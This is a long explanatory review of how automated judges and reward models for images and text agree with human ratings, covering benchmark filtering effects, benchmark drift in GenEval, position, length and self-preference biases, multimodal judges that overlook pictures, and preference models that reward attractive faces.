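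For the first three tasks, Hu and colleagues filtered the pairs twice. Nine models first judged every pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair. The team discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of its verdicts (17 of 18) agreed. Three professional annotators then rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale. The team dropped pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart, whose average rating was close to the middle of the scale, or whose majority vote ended in a tie.

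The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label, counting both orders.

| Auto-rater | Generating | Editing | Text and pictures | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |

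On the three filtered tasks, the annotators agreed with each other 95% to 96% of the time, excluding ties. The auto-raters fell short of this rate, and taking a majority vote over nine runs closed little of the gap. It raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by about one point and didn't help Qwen3-VL, so most of their errors weren't random.

Specialised image auto-raters did worse than the best general models at judging generated pictures. HPSv3 scored 60.2%, PickScore 58.6%, VQAScore 58.3%, ImageReward 54.0% and CLIPScore 51.0%, while guessing would score 50%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the preference models did poorly because several of them were trained on pictures from much older generators. That can't be the whole explanation for VQAScore, which wasn't trained on human preferences. It measures whether a picture matches its prompt, and when both pictures match fairly well,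 people choose between them for other reasons.

### What the filtering does to the figures

One filter removes pairs on which the auto-raters nearly all agreed, which makes the test harder for auto-raters. The other removes pairs on which people disagreed, which makes human agreement look higher than it would on ordinary pairs.

| Pairs | Number | Auto-rater agrees with a person | Two people agree |
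|---|---|---|---|
| Removed as easy for auto-raters | 40 | 95% | 95% |
| Kept in the test | 30 | 74% | 95% |
| Removed because people disagreed | 30 | 55% | 60% |
| All pairs | 100 | 77% | 85% |

People lead the auto-rater by 21 points on the pairs in the test, but by only about 8 over all 100 pairs. The true proportions could make the difference larger or smaller. Either way, 74.4% is not a reliable estimate of Gemini 3 Pro's agreement with people on everyday pictures, nor is 95% a reliable estimate of the human ceiling.

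The first filter also removed the auto-raters' most widely shared mistakes from the test. The team counted a pair as "easy" if the models agreed with each other, and discarded those pairs before any annotator saw them. This would have included any pair where nearly all nine models preferred a picture that people would have rejected. There may have been a fair number of these pairs, since research on panels has found that different models often make the same mistakes.

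The filter may also favour auto-raters that weren't among its nine models, such as Gemini 3 Pro and the Qwen3-VL models, over those that were, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5 is wrong about a pair in both orders and the other eight models are right, only 16 of the 18 verdicts agree, so the pair stays in and counts against GPT-5. If all nine models are right about a pair that Gemini 3 Pro would have got wrong, all 18 verdicts agree and the pair is removed. This could account for some of Gemini 3 Pro's lead on the first three tasks, but its largest lead, nine points over GPT-5, is on reasoning, where the team didn't use this filter.

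### Which pictures, and from which generator

Agreement also varied with the source of the prompts. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on generated pictures ranged from 71.2% on prompts from WISE, a benchmark of world knowledge, to 80.1% on prompts from RealUnify, another benchmark. GPT-4o scored 65.1% on RealUnify but only 52.3% on WISE. Each source supplied only about 100 pairs, so the standard errors are around four or five points, but WISE was the hardest or close to the hardest for most auto-raters. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting text-to-image evaluation with Gecko*, also examine what can go wrong when an evaluation uses only one subset of prompts.

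In editing, the auto-raters agreed with people most often on tasks that required a lot of text in the image, such as a poster or a comic. GPT-4o agreed with people on 76.3% of these, 11 points above its editing average, and Gemini 3 Pro on 84.6%. Spelling is one of the few things in an image that an auto-rater can check word by word against the prompt. GPT-4o still missed the misspelling "MUSEM" on the airport sign.

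A larger and more consistent difference depended on whether one generator or two had made the outputs.

| Task | Auto-rater | Same generator | Different generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | GPT-5 | 66.8 | 75.6 |
| Generating | Gemini 3 Pro | 70.4 | 79.7 |
| Generating | Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.1 | 71.0 |
| Editing | GPT-5 | 71.7 | 76.2 |
| Text and pictures | GPT-5 | 69.4 | 82.1 |

Two outputs from the same generator usually have similar strengths and weaknesses, so they are harder for an auto-rater to tell apart than outputs from different generators. The difference in accuracy reached 12.7 points for GPT-5 on text and pictures together. Someone compiling a leaderboard compares different generators and can expect accuracy closer to the right-hand column. A developer who picks the best of several pictures from one generator, or trains that generator on ratings, needs the auto-rater to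 make the harder distinctions. Quoting a single accuracy for both uses would overstate how reliable the auto-rater is for the developer.

On the reasoning task, auto-raters strongly favoured responses that contained pictures. When the better response had a picture and the other was only text, GPT-5 chose correctly 88.2% of the time. When the better response was the text, GPT-5 was right only 38.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. The same gap was 27.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. Sketches can help with a spatial problem, and the models may have treated them as a sign of careful work. The labels on this task record whether the reasoning was sound, so the bias led to wrong verdicts rather than just differences in taste.

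A few results cover auto-raters newer than Gemini 3 Pro. Kao and colleagues measured 70.8% agreement for Gemini 3 Flash when it chose directly between two pictures. Both they and Hu and colleagues report 59.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, which suggests that they used the same pairs. If so, Gemini 3 Flash is about level with GPT-5. *MDMR-Bench* (2026), a test of pictures based on several reference images, replaced Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as its judge. The same three generators stayed on top, while three lower ones changed order. The top of the ranking therefore doesn't depend much on which of these two judges is used, but the comparison didn't involve people, and both judges used checklists that Gemini had written.

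### Editing pictures, one criterion at a time

A pairwise verdict doesn't show which part of the judgement went wrong. *TECCI* (Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement separately for three aspects of an edited picture: whether it followed the instruction, whether it left everything else unchanged, and whether it looked natural. Five people rated each of 1,315 edits from each of five generators, scoring each aspect from 1 to 5. The auto-rater, Gemini 3 Flash, listed the requested and unrequested changes before scoring. The team ran it five times on each picture and averaged the scores.

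| Criterion | Alpha among people | Alpha between auto-rater and people |
|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 0.612 | 0.549 |
| Leaving the rest unchanged | 0.592 | 0.524 |
| Visual quality | 0.556 | 0.607 |

The auto-rater came close to the human ceiling on all three and exceeded it on visual quality. As with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, this doesn't mean it judges better than people, because averaging its five runs removes some noise that individual raters still have. It did worst, relative to people, on finding unrequested changes, which requires comparing two whole pictures with no clue from the instruction about where to look.

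Agrawal and colleagues also report that the auto-rater matched human verdicts 74.7% of the time. They appear to mean an overall pass or fail, where an edit passes only if it averages at least 4.5 on every criterion. By human ratings, only about 17% of the edits passed. An auto-rater that failed every edit would then be right about 83% of the time, so 74.7% would be a poor result. The alphas are better evidence of how well the auto-rater works, because they use the full scale and correct for chance agreement.

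The auto-rater ranked the generators almost the same way people did. Both put Nano Banana Pro first, Seedream 5.0 Lite fourth and GPT Image 1.5 last by a wide margin, and they disagreed only on the order of two nearly tied generators. The auto-rater's pass rates for following instructions were 12 to 20 points higher than people's, even after the team rescaled its scores to match the average and spread of the human scores. The auto-rater judged all the edits and people judged only a sample, but the team treats the gap in pass rates as a bias.

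People ranked the models differently in a separate study that asked which of two side-by-side edits they preferred. GPT Image 1.5 beat Seedream on the harder, hand-written instructions and was about level with it on the others. Its earlier failures came mainly from changing too much of the original picture. Raters may not mind this when choosing between two attractive results, but they will mark it down when asked specifically about unrequested changes. An auto-rater that perfectly matched one of these human rankings would therefore disagree with the other.

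### When generators improve and the test doesn't

An auto-rater's agreement with people can also change over time. GenEval, a 2023 test, checks whether pictures show simple combinations of objects, colours, numbers and positions. It finds objects with a detector and identifies their colours with CLIP. When it came out, its results matched people's judgements on 83% of pictures.

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with newer generators in *GenEval 2*. They collected over 23,000 human annotations of pictures by eight generators, with three people judging each picture. The second and third columns below give the percentage of pictures that passed according to GenEval and to people. The last column gives the calculated percentage that GenEval would pass if it misjudged 17% of correct pictures and 17% of incorrect ones.

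| Generator | GenEval | People | With a constant 17% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 54 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 67 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 68 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 65 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 75 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 78 |

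The gap between GenEval's scores and human judgments grew from about 2 points for the oldest generator to 17.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. That last gap is much larger than the two- or three-point gains that research papers often present as progress. Kamath and colleagues call the growing gap "benchmark drift" and attribute it to changes in generated images that GenEval's old detector and CLIP can't handle.

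The last column suggests a simpler explanation for most of the gap. When a generator is weak, the bad pictures GenEval wrongly passes roughly offset the good ones it wrongly fails. A strong generator makes few bad pictures, so nearly all of GenEval's errors lower its score. A constant error rate of 17% predicts all eight GenEval scores to within four points, so GenEval may have become much less useful with little loss of accuracy.

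GenEval ranks some generators in the wrong order. For example, it scores Bagel 3.4 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while people put Gemini 5.4 points ahead. If GenEval's error rate were the same for every generator, the scores would be closer together but the order would not change, so its errors must also depend on the generator.

Another experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that auto-raters fall behind newer image generators. The team ran VQAScore with three versions of the Qwen vision-language model, released between August 2024 and September 2025, and measured how often it scored a correct picture above an incorrect one (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the share of pictures that are correct. Each version did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. Newer generators may also make subtler mistakes, but that alone wouldn't explain why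 the decline started at a different point for each version.

By 2025, GenEval was also too easy. People passed about 95% or more of the pictures from the four newest generators when these worked from longer, rewritten prompts, so the scores barely separated them. GenEval may also be wrong about many of the pictures it still fails. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval had failed and passed 190 of them, although no people checked its judgments.

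Kamath and colleagues' replacement has 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten elements to get right. People judged that the best generator got every element right in only 35.8% of its pictures. Their auto-rater, Soft-TIFA, has a model answer one question about each element and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the right answers, so that one serious error lowers the score sharply. For the picture with four red cups instead of three, if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 for each of the five correct elements and 0.1 for the number, the ordinary average is 0.81 and the geometric mean is 0.65.

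On these GenEval 2 prompts, Soft-TIFA scored a correct picture above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. VQAScore's 58.3% on Multimodal RewardBench 2 came from an older underlying model and from pairs that researchers had selected to be difficult, so its two figures aren't directly comparable. The tasks also differed, because GenEval 2 tested whether VQAScore could recognise what the prompt asked for in a picture, while Multimodal RewardBench 2 tested whether it could predict which picture people would prefer.

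## Biases from order, length and authorship

GenEval ranked two generators in the wrong order because its errors hurt one more than the other. Prompted judges also make errors that favor some outputs over others, and researchers have traced many of them to the order of the outputs, their length or the model that wrote them. The usual test changes one of these features while holding quality constant, so quality can't explain any change in the verdict.

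### Order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an output because of where it appears. Developers can test for it by having the judge compare each pair twice, with the order of the outputs swapped the second time, and counting how often the winner changes.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) showed models 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers from Arena, with each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict both times on 89.4% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on 85.8%, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 83.0% and GPT-6 Luna on 78.5%. Small, older models can be much less consistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Llama 3 8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs.

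Some verdicts that change when the order is swapped are noise, because an unsure judge may choose differently even when the order stays the same. Bias shows up as changes that mostly favour one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) sorted three judges' inconsistent verdicts on pairs of SummEval summaries by the position they favoured. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second on 794 pairs and whichever came first on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more balanced, choosing the second on 68 pairs and the first on 38.

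The direction of position bias can depend on the task and the prompt. GPT-4o-mini mostly favoured the second summary in that test (273 pairs to 27), but when Yagubyan gave it 29 questions, the first answer won most of the runs on 21 of them. A developer therefore has to measure it on the material and instructions the judge will use.

Suppose a judge compares generators X and Y on 100 prompts in both orders, and picks the first output in 120 of its 200 verdicts, or 60%. This could happen if it picks the same generator in both orders on 80 prompts, X on 48 and Y on 32, and always picks the first output on the other 20.

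| | X first | Y first | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins for X | 68 | 48 | 58 |
| Wins for Y | 32 | 52 | 42 |

If the judge saw every pair in the same order, that order would decide whether X or Y won. Averaging over both orders removes that advantage and puts X ahead, but it splits the 20 position-driven pairs evenly, regardless of which answers people prefer. If people preferred X on 16 of the 20, X should have 64 wins, but averaging gives it 58. Averaging also can't correct an error that the judge makes in both orders, such as choosing Y's answers because they are longer.

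The 60% figure can understate how many verdicts depend on the order. A judge that always picked whichever output came first on 30 pairs and whichever came second on 10 would also pick the first 60% of the time, but order would decide twice as many of its verdicts.

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. Showing each pair once, in a random order, gives X the same 58% on average. If prompts are plentiful, the 200 calls in the example are better used on 200 prompts in one order each, which give a standard error of about 3.5 points, than on 100 prompts in both orders, which give about 4.4. But only judging both orders shows which verdicts depended on position.

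Swapping can also make a judge look less accurate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it lowered accuracy on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, by 11.1 points for GPT-4o and 6.5 for Llama. One likely reason is that conflicting verdicts become ties, which can't match a label that names a winner. In the example, a judge using one order would be right by luck on about half of the 20 position-driven pairs, so calling them all ties would lower its measured accuracy by about ten points without making any judgement worse.

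### Length and style

Length bias is a preference for longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. It became a well-known problem on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a prompted judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews findings that GPT-4, as a judge, favoured the longer of two answers of comparable quality. A developer could therefore raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer.

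Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, corrects for this with a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{model beats baseline}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q + d + \ell)}}$$

Here *q* is the model's general advantage over the baseline, *d* adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt, and *ℓ* is the effect of the difference in length. After fitting the regression, the method recalculates the win rate with *ℓ* set to zero. If *q* and *d* are zero and *ℓ* is 0.6, the model wins 65% of the time before the correction and 50% after.

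The correction needs no further verdicts, but it doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail. If a model's answers are longer because they include steps that the baseline leaves out, the regression may remove some of the credit the model deserves. AdapAlpaca, a later variant, instead compares answers with reference answers of similar length, which requires producing references of several lengths.

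Padding an answer with words that add no content tests whether a judge prefers length itself. In *Judging the Judges*, three of the five judges favoured padded answers, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44 on a measure where zero is neutral. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version at −0.12. When the shorter answer was incomplete, every judge picked the longer one at least 88% of the time, so GPT-4o and Claude rewarded completeness but not filler.

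Length bias seems to have shrunk in some settings. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added the same harmless filler to answers from LLMBar. Their measure of bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax M2 models. Norman and colleagues used a different measure on MT-Bench and found that all 21 judges scored below 0.011, though they warn that this may not hold for other tasks or rubrics.

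Attempts to remove length bias from preference models have sometimes reversed it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer models penalise long answers, after their developers curated the training data to prevent a preference for length. Some of these models score a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

None of this shows whether judges now favour formatting or a confident tone instead of length. The padding tests vary the number of words, so a judge could pass them and still favour headings, bullet points or firm assertions. Testing for this would mean giving the judge the same content with and without headings, or the same claims worded more or less confidently. The remedy would be to convert all answers to one plain format before judging, but that would remove useful tables as well as decoration.

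### Authorship

A judge may give high scores to its own model's answers because they are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier studies for treating the difference between a judge's scores for its own answers and for other models' answers as bias. They instead compare the scores with separate "gold" judgements, which stand in for the answers' actual quality.

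In *Long-Span Question-Answering*, an early Google DeepMind experiment, Bohnet, Swersky and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo answer questions about *Les Misérables* and then judge each other's answers alongside their own. To find out whether each model favoured itself, they reported how often the two judges agreed, which was on 71.2% of 500 questions. This rate doesn't show which answers the judges preferred when they disagreed. It would be the same if each judge had picked its own answer in all 144 disagreements, which would suggest strong self-preference, or if the disagreements had split evenly in both directions, which would suggest none.

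Han and Kim used human votes on Arena as the standard, and the table shows how much higher or lower each judge scored a company's models than the voters did. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5. Claude is Anthropic's model family.

| Judge | Anthropic's models | Google's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.101 | +0.081 | −0.019 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.072 | +0.091 | +0.002 |
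| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.104 | +0.126 | +0.099 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.245 | −0.114 | −0.074 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.110 | +0.155 | +0.125 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite all favour their own company's models, but authorship may explain only part of this. All three Claude judges also favour Google's models, Haiku almost as much as Flash-Lite does. Much of Flash-Lite's apparent bias towards Google may therefore reflect a preference that other judges share but Arena's voters don't. OpenAI's Luna favours Anthropic's models most.

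*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested another explanation. A model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so it might choose its own wrong answer by mistake. The team took questions that a judge had got wrong, measured how often it chose its own wrong answer over a better one, and then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question.

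On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65.4% probability of being better, compared with 42.1% for other models' wrong answers. Only the difference of about 23 points can count as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control left 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

Judges varied widely around that average. Some favoured other models' wrong answers over their own, while the larger Qwen2.5 models still clearly preferred their own. Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the 10.4% may not hold for current ones. Asking a judge to reason before its verdict didn't reliably reduce self-preference, and increased it in some Qwen models.

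Removing a model's name may not hide its authorship, because its style can give it away. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it returned when they removed stylistic differences more thoroughly, perhaps because the judge also favours the content its own model tends to produce. A developer can instead avoid judges made by the same companies as the models being compared, but a few companies make most of the leading models. In Han and Kim's data, excluding models from each judge's own company would have removed 31% to 63% of the comparisons.

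### Separating preference from quality

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, compared twelve multimodal models as judges to estimate how much each favours itself. In their method, Philautia-Eval, each model wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 photographs. All twelve then scored every caption, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, producing 1.29 million scores.

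The team averaged the scores into a table with a row for each caption writer and a column for each judge. They standardised each column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, to make harsh and lenient judges comparable. They then standardised each row in the same way to remove the judges' shared opinion of that writer's captions. The resulting scores show which judges rate a writer unusually high or low.

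Suppose that after the first step the twelve judges rate a model's captions at 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the model rates them at 1.0. The 0.4 is the judges' estimate of the captions' quality. The model's own rating is 0.6 higher, or two standard deviations, so its self-preference score is 2.

All twelve models had positive self-preference scores, both with and without references. Without bias, about half the scores should have been negative. With references, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to one of its own captions, which mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture and called pieces of wood beehives. Most of the other judges scored it below their usual level.

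The scores measure how much a judge stands out from the others, not how many points it adds. With twelve judges, the highest possible score is about 3.3, and a judge could reach it by being one point more generous than eleven others that agreed exactly. The method also treats the judges' shared opinion as quality, so it would miss a bias that all twelve shared.

Some models also favoured related models. Nine of the twelve ratings that the four Qwen-based models gave one another were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reuse parts of its training material or components. Koyama and colleagues suggest that shared components and data may be the cause, but they also found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other, though they come from different companies and have no publicly known connection.

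Pomms, the proposed remedy, combines several judges, choosing and weighting them to fit human ratings. A five-model version gave its own members' captions preference scores between −0.90 and 0.67, compared with 1.05 to 3.03 when the members judged themselves. Its rank correlation with human ratings was slightly higher than GPT-4o's on the Nebula test set (0.564 compared with 0.561) but lower on Flickr8k-Expert (0.590 compared with 0.615). Pomms therefore reduces self-preference with little or no loss of accuracy on the kind of data it was fitted to, but it needs five models for every caption and used about 26,000 human ratings for training.

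A judge can also be related to a generator through the generator's training data. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one. If they then use the larger model as the judge, it may favour the small model because the small model has learned its style. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, confirmed this bias across several models and benchmarks and found it harder to detect than other known biases. The small model may have a different name and maker, in which case a check for self-preference would miss the bias.

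One way to test for leakage is to train two copies of the same model on answers from two different teachers, then have both teachers judge the two students. If each teacher rates its own student higher, a difference in quality can't explain both ratings. Choosing an unrelated judge avoids the problem, but a developer comparing other companies' models often can't find out what data those models were trained on.

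### Judges that overlook the picture

A multimodal judge may be biased because it fails to use the picture. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) had 26 models score written answers to questions about pictures, using a scale from 1 to 10. They then changed the picture or the question and had the models score the same answers again. The test has 1,804 examples drawn from 29 benchmarks.

Five of the nine changes should lower the score, because they remove or replace something that the judge needs. The measure for these is the drop as a share of the largest possible drop:

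$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\max(y - \hat{y},\, 0)}{y - 1}$$

Here *y* is the original score and *ŷ* is the score after the change. If an answer scores 9 with its picture and 7 with a black rectangle in its place, the sensitivity is 2/8, or 0.25. A judge that relies on the picture should have a sensitivity close to 1.

| Change | Average of all judges | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 |
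|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle instead of the picture | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.680 | 0.192 |
| No question | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.589 | 0.211 |
| Neither picture nor question | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.917 | 0.200 |
| Unrelated question | 0.976 | 0.982 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| Unrelated picture | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.296 |

Nearly every judge noticed when an answer didn't fit the question, but many hardly reacted when it didn't fit the picture. GPT-5.1 gave answers high scores even when it had neither the question nor the picture. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did much better, which suggests that the problem depends on how developers train each model. Gemini 2.5 Pro helped write the test's questions, so the Gemini models' high scores warrant a little caution.

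The other four changes shouldn't affect the score. They add a detailed caption to the question, add an unrelated picture to a text-only task, alter the picture's appearance without changing its meaning, or print words from the question on the picture. For these, the test divides the size of the score's change by the largest possible change and subtracts the result from one. The averages were between 0.835 and 0.905. A judge can do well on this part of the test by ignoring the picture, so the first five changes matter more.

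Lee and colleagues repeated the test on three judges with an option to abstain, since forcing a judge to score an answer without its picture may seem unfair. The judges abstained in 6.5% to 26.1% of cases. Average sensitivity to removing the picture or the question then fell in the remaining cases, from 0.377 to 0.176 for Qwen3-VL-8B. This is probably because the judge had abstained where it detected that material was missing, so the remaining cases were those where it had not detected this.

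Telling the models to inspect the question, picture and answer separately before scoring helped a little. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's average over all nine changes from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645, but made their replies longer.

A judge that neglects the picture has to rely on the answer's wording, and detailed wording can look like accuracy. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) calls this informativeness bias. The more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of the pairs in its original test set, and judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the paper raised that share to 50%, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that was right on 90% of the pairs where the more informative answer was better, and on 15% of the others, would score 66% on the original set and 52.5% on the even split, almost exactly matching these results.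 An ordinary overall accuracy can therefore hide an almost complete failure on the pairs where checking the picture matters most.

### Changing the judge or adding more

A developer who finds a bias may switch to a newer or larger judge. Yang and colleagues tested whether this helps by having four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2 judge the same answers from four datasets. They compared each model with the next larger or newer one. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the MiniMax updates brought a significant improvement, and the only Qwen3 step that did was from the smallest model to the second smallest, on two of the datasets.

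The best judge also depended on the dataset. Among the eight models and two others that the team tested for reference, GLM-5.1 was best on LLMBar, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM and mimo-v2-pro on votes from Arena. On LLMBar, more accurate judges changed fewer verdicts when the team swapped the order of the answers, but MiniMax-M2.7 still changed 14.7%. That relationship is partly arithmetic, because each LLMBar pair has a correct answer and a changed verdict must therefore be wrong in one of the two orders. A judge with 90% accuracy over both orders can't change more than 20% of its verdicts.

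Sampling the same judge several times and taking a majority vote barely improved accuracy. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Its errors had a correlation of at least 0.94, so most of the extra votes repeated the first.

Repeated votes correct only the errors that vary from run to run. Under the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use, five votes with independent errors would raise a judge's accuracy from 80% to 94%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.7, about what the MiniMax judges had, five votes would raise it only to 80.7%.

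Panels of different models also performed worse than they would have if their errors were independent. All nine members of Kohli's panel were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and no voting method could correct those errors. A panel can still cancel biases that point in different directions, as Pomms does with self-preference.

Letting two judges debate produced much larger changes. When Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3-1.7B with GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But their program counted any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A. It also didn't save the replies, so it's impossible to tell from the records whether the gain came from the debate, the stronger model taking over, or fewer unreadable replies.

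A developer without human labels might accept a result only if a second company's judge confirms it. Han and Kim tested this on 23 pairs of chatbots where Arena's voters had a clear favourite. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favourite on 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the other, so requiring them to agree gained nothing. GPT-6 Luna, run with its reasoning switched off, reached a clear verdict on 14 pairs and was right on only seven of those.

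When Luna's verdicts counted only if either of the other judges agreed, seven of the remaining eight were correct, but 15 of the 23 pairs had no verdict. Sampling Luna more often didn't fix its errors. On 16 of the pairs, it didn't settle on the voters' favourite at any sample size up to 100. Han and Kim needed the human votes to know that Luna was the judge to drop.

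## What image preference models reward besides quality

Comparing an auto-rater with human votes can't reveal a bias that the voters share. If people tend to choose the picture with the better-looking person, a preference model trained on their votes will learn to do the same, which will make it match new votes more closely.

An auto-rater makes an error when it disagrees with people, as GPT-4o did when it voted for the picture with the misspelt museum sign. An inherited bias is a pattern the model has copied from people's votes that is unrelated to what the developer wants to measure. Comparing an auto-rater with human labels exposes errors, but finding inherited biases takes other methods, such as changing one feature of a picture at a time or examining how people vote.

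### Attractive faces

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, first had 47 people each rank 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". The participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity. They believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits.

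The main test compared only the two photographs in each set, since neither could have flaws from a generator. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether the instruction mentioned fidelity (*p* = 0.0018) or aesthetic preference (*p* = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic instruction (*p* = 0.028). These *p*-values make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the effect. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have rated a face as more attractive because they had just ranked it first.

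To see how this could affect a leaderboard, the team treated the rankings as votes between two hypothetical image generators. The less attractive photograph from each set stood in for one generator's output, and the more attractive generated face for the other's. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces led by an average of about 124 Elo points, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons. When the team instead used the more attractive photograph and the less attractive generated face, the photographs led by only 12 points, equivalent to winning 52% of comparisons.

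The average gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first contest and 10 in the second. A straight line through the two results puts the generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead at equal attractiveness, so participants apparently saw little difference in quality between them and the photographs. Mannering and colleagues suggest that attractiveness can override fidelity, but it may only have decided between pictures that looked equally real to participants. An automatic detector rated the generated faces more likely to be fake in 87 of 100 sets, though it may rely on traces that people can't see. The team presents the contests as evidence of a vulnerability, not as a measurement of any actual leaderboard.

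The team then tested whether preference models had learned the same tendency. They took 100 portraits and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken each of 40 attributes separately, producing 16,000 pictures. They scored every picture with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how closely the scores followed the strength of each edit. MPS in the table is a preference model from 2024.

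| Scoring model | Learned from human preferences | Correlation with "attractive" | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | Yes | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | Yes | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | No | Weaker than 0.31 | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | No | Weaker than 0.27 | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

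Several of the preference models began as copies of CLIP, so CLIP's result suggests that they probably learned most of their preference for attractive faces from the votes. ImageReward's correlation may be lower because its annotators' instructions stressed match and fidelity, but it also started from a different model. Using captions that a language model wrote for each picture removed ImageReward's correlation and usually weakened those of the other four models without removing them.

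An edit that makes a face more "attractive" may also smooth the skin or improve the lighting. The team therefore tested HPSv3, whose training data included real photographs, on two sets of unedited portraits. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels on both sets, so attractiveness accounted for about 12% of the variation in scores. The team also ran a regression on all 40 attributes, increasing a penalty that removed the weaker predictors first. "Attractive" remained until the penalty reached 0.63, while the second-to-last attribute, "wearing a hat", dropped out at 0.25.

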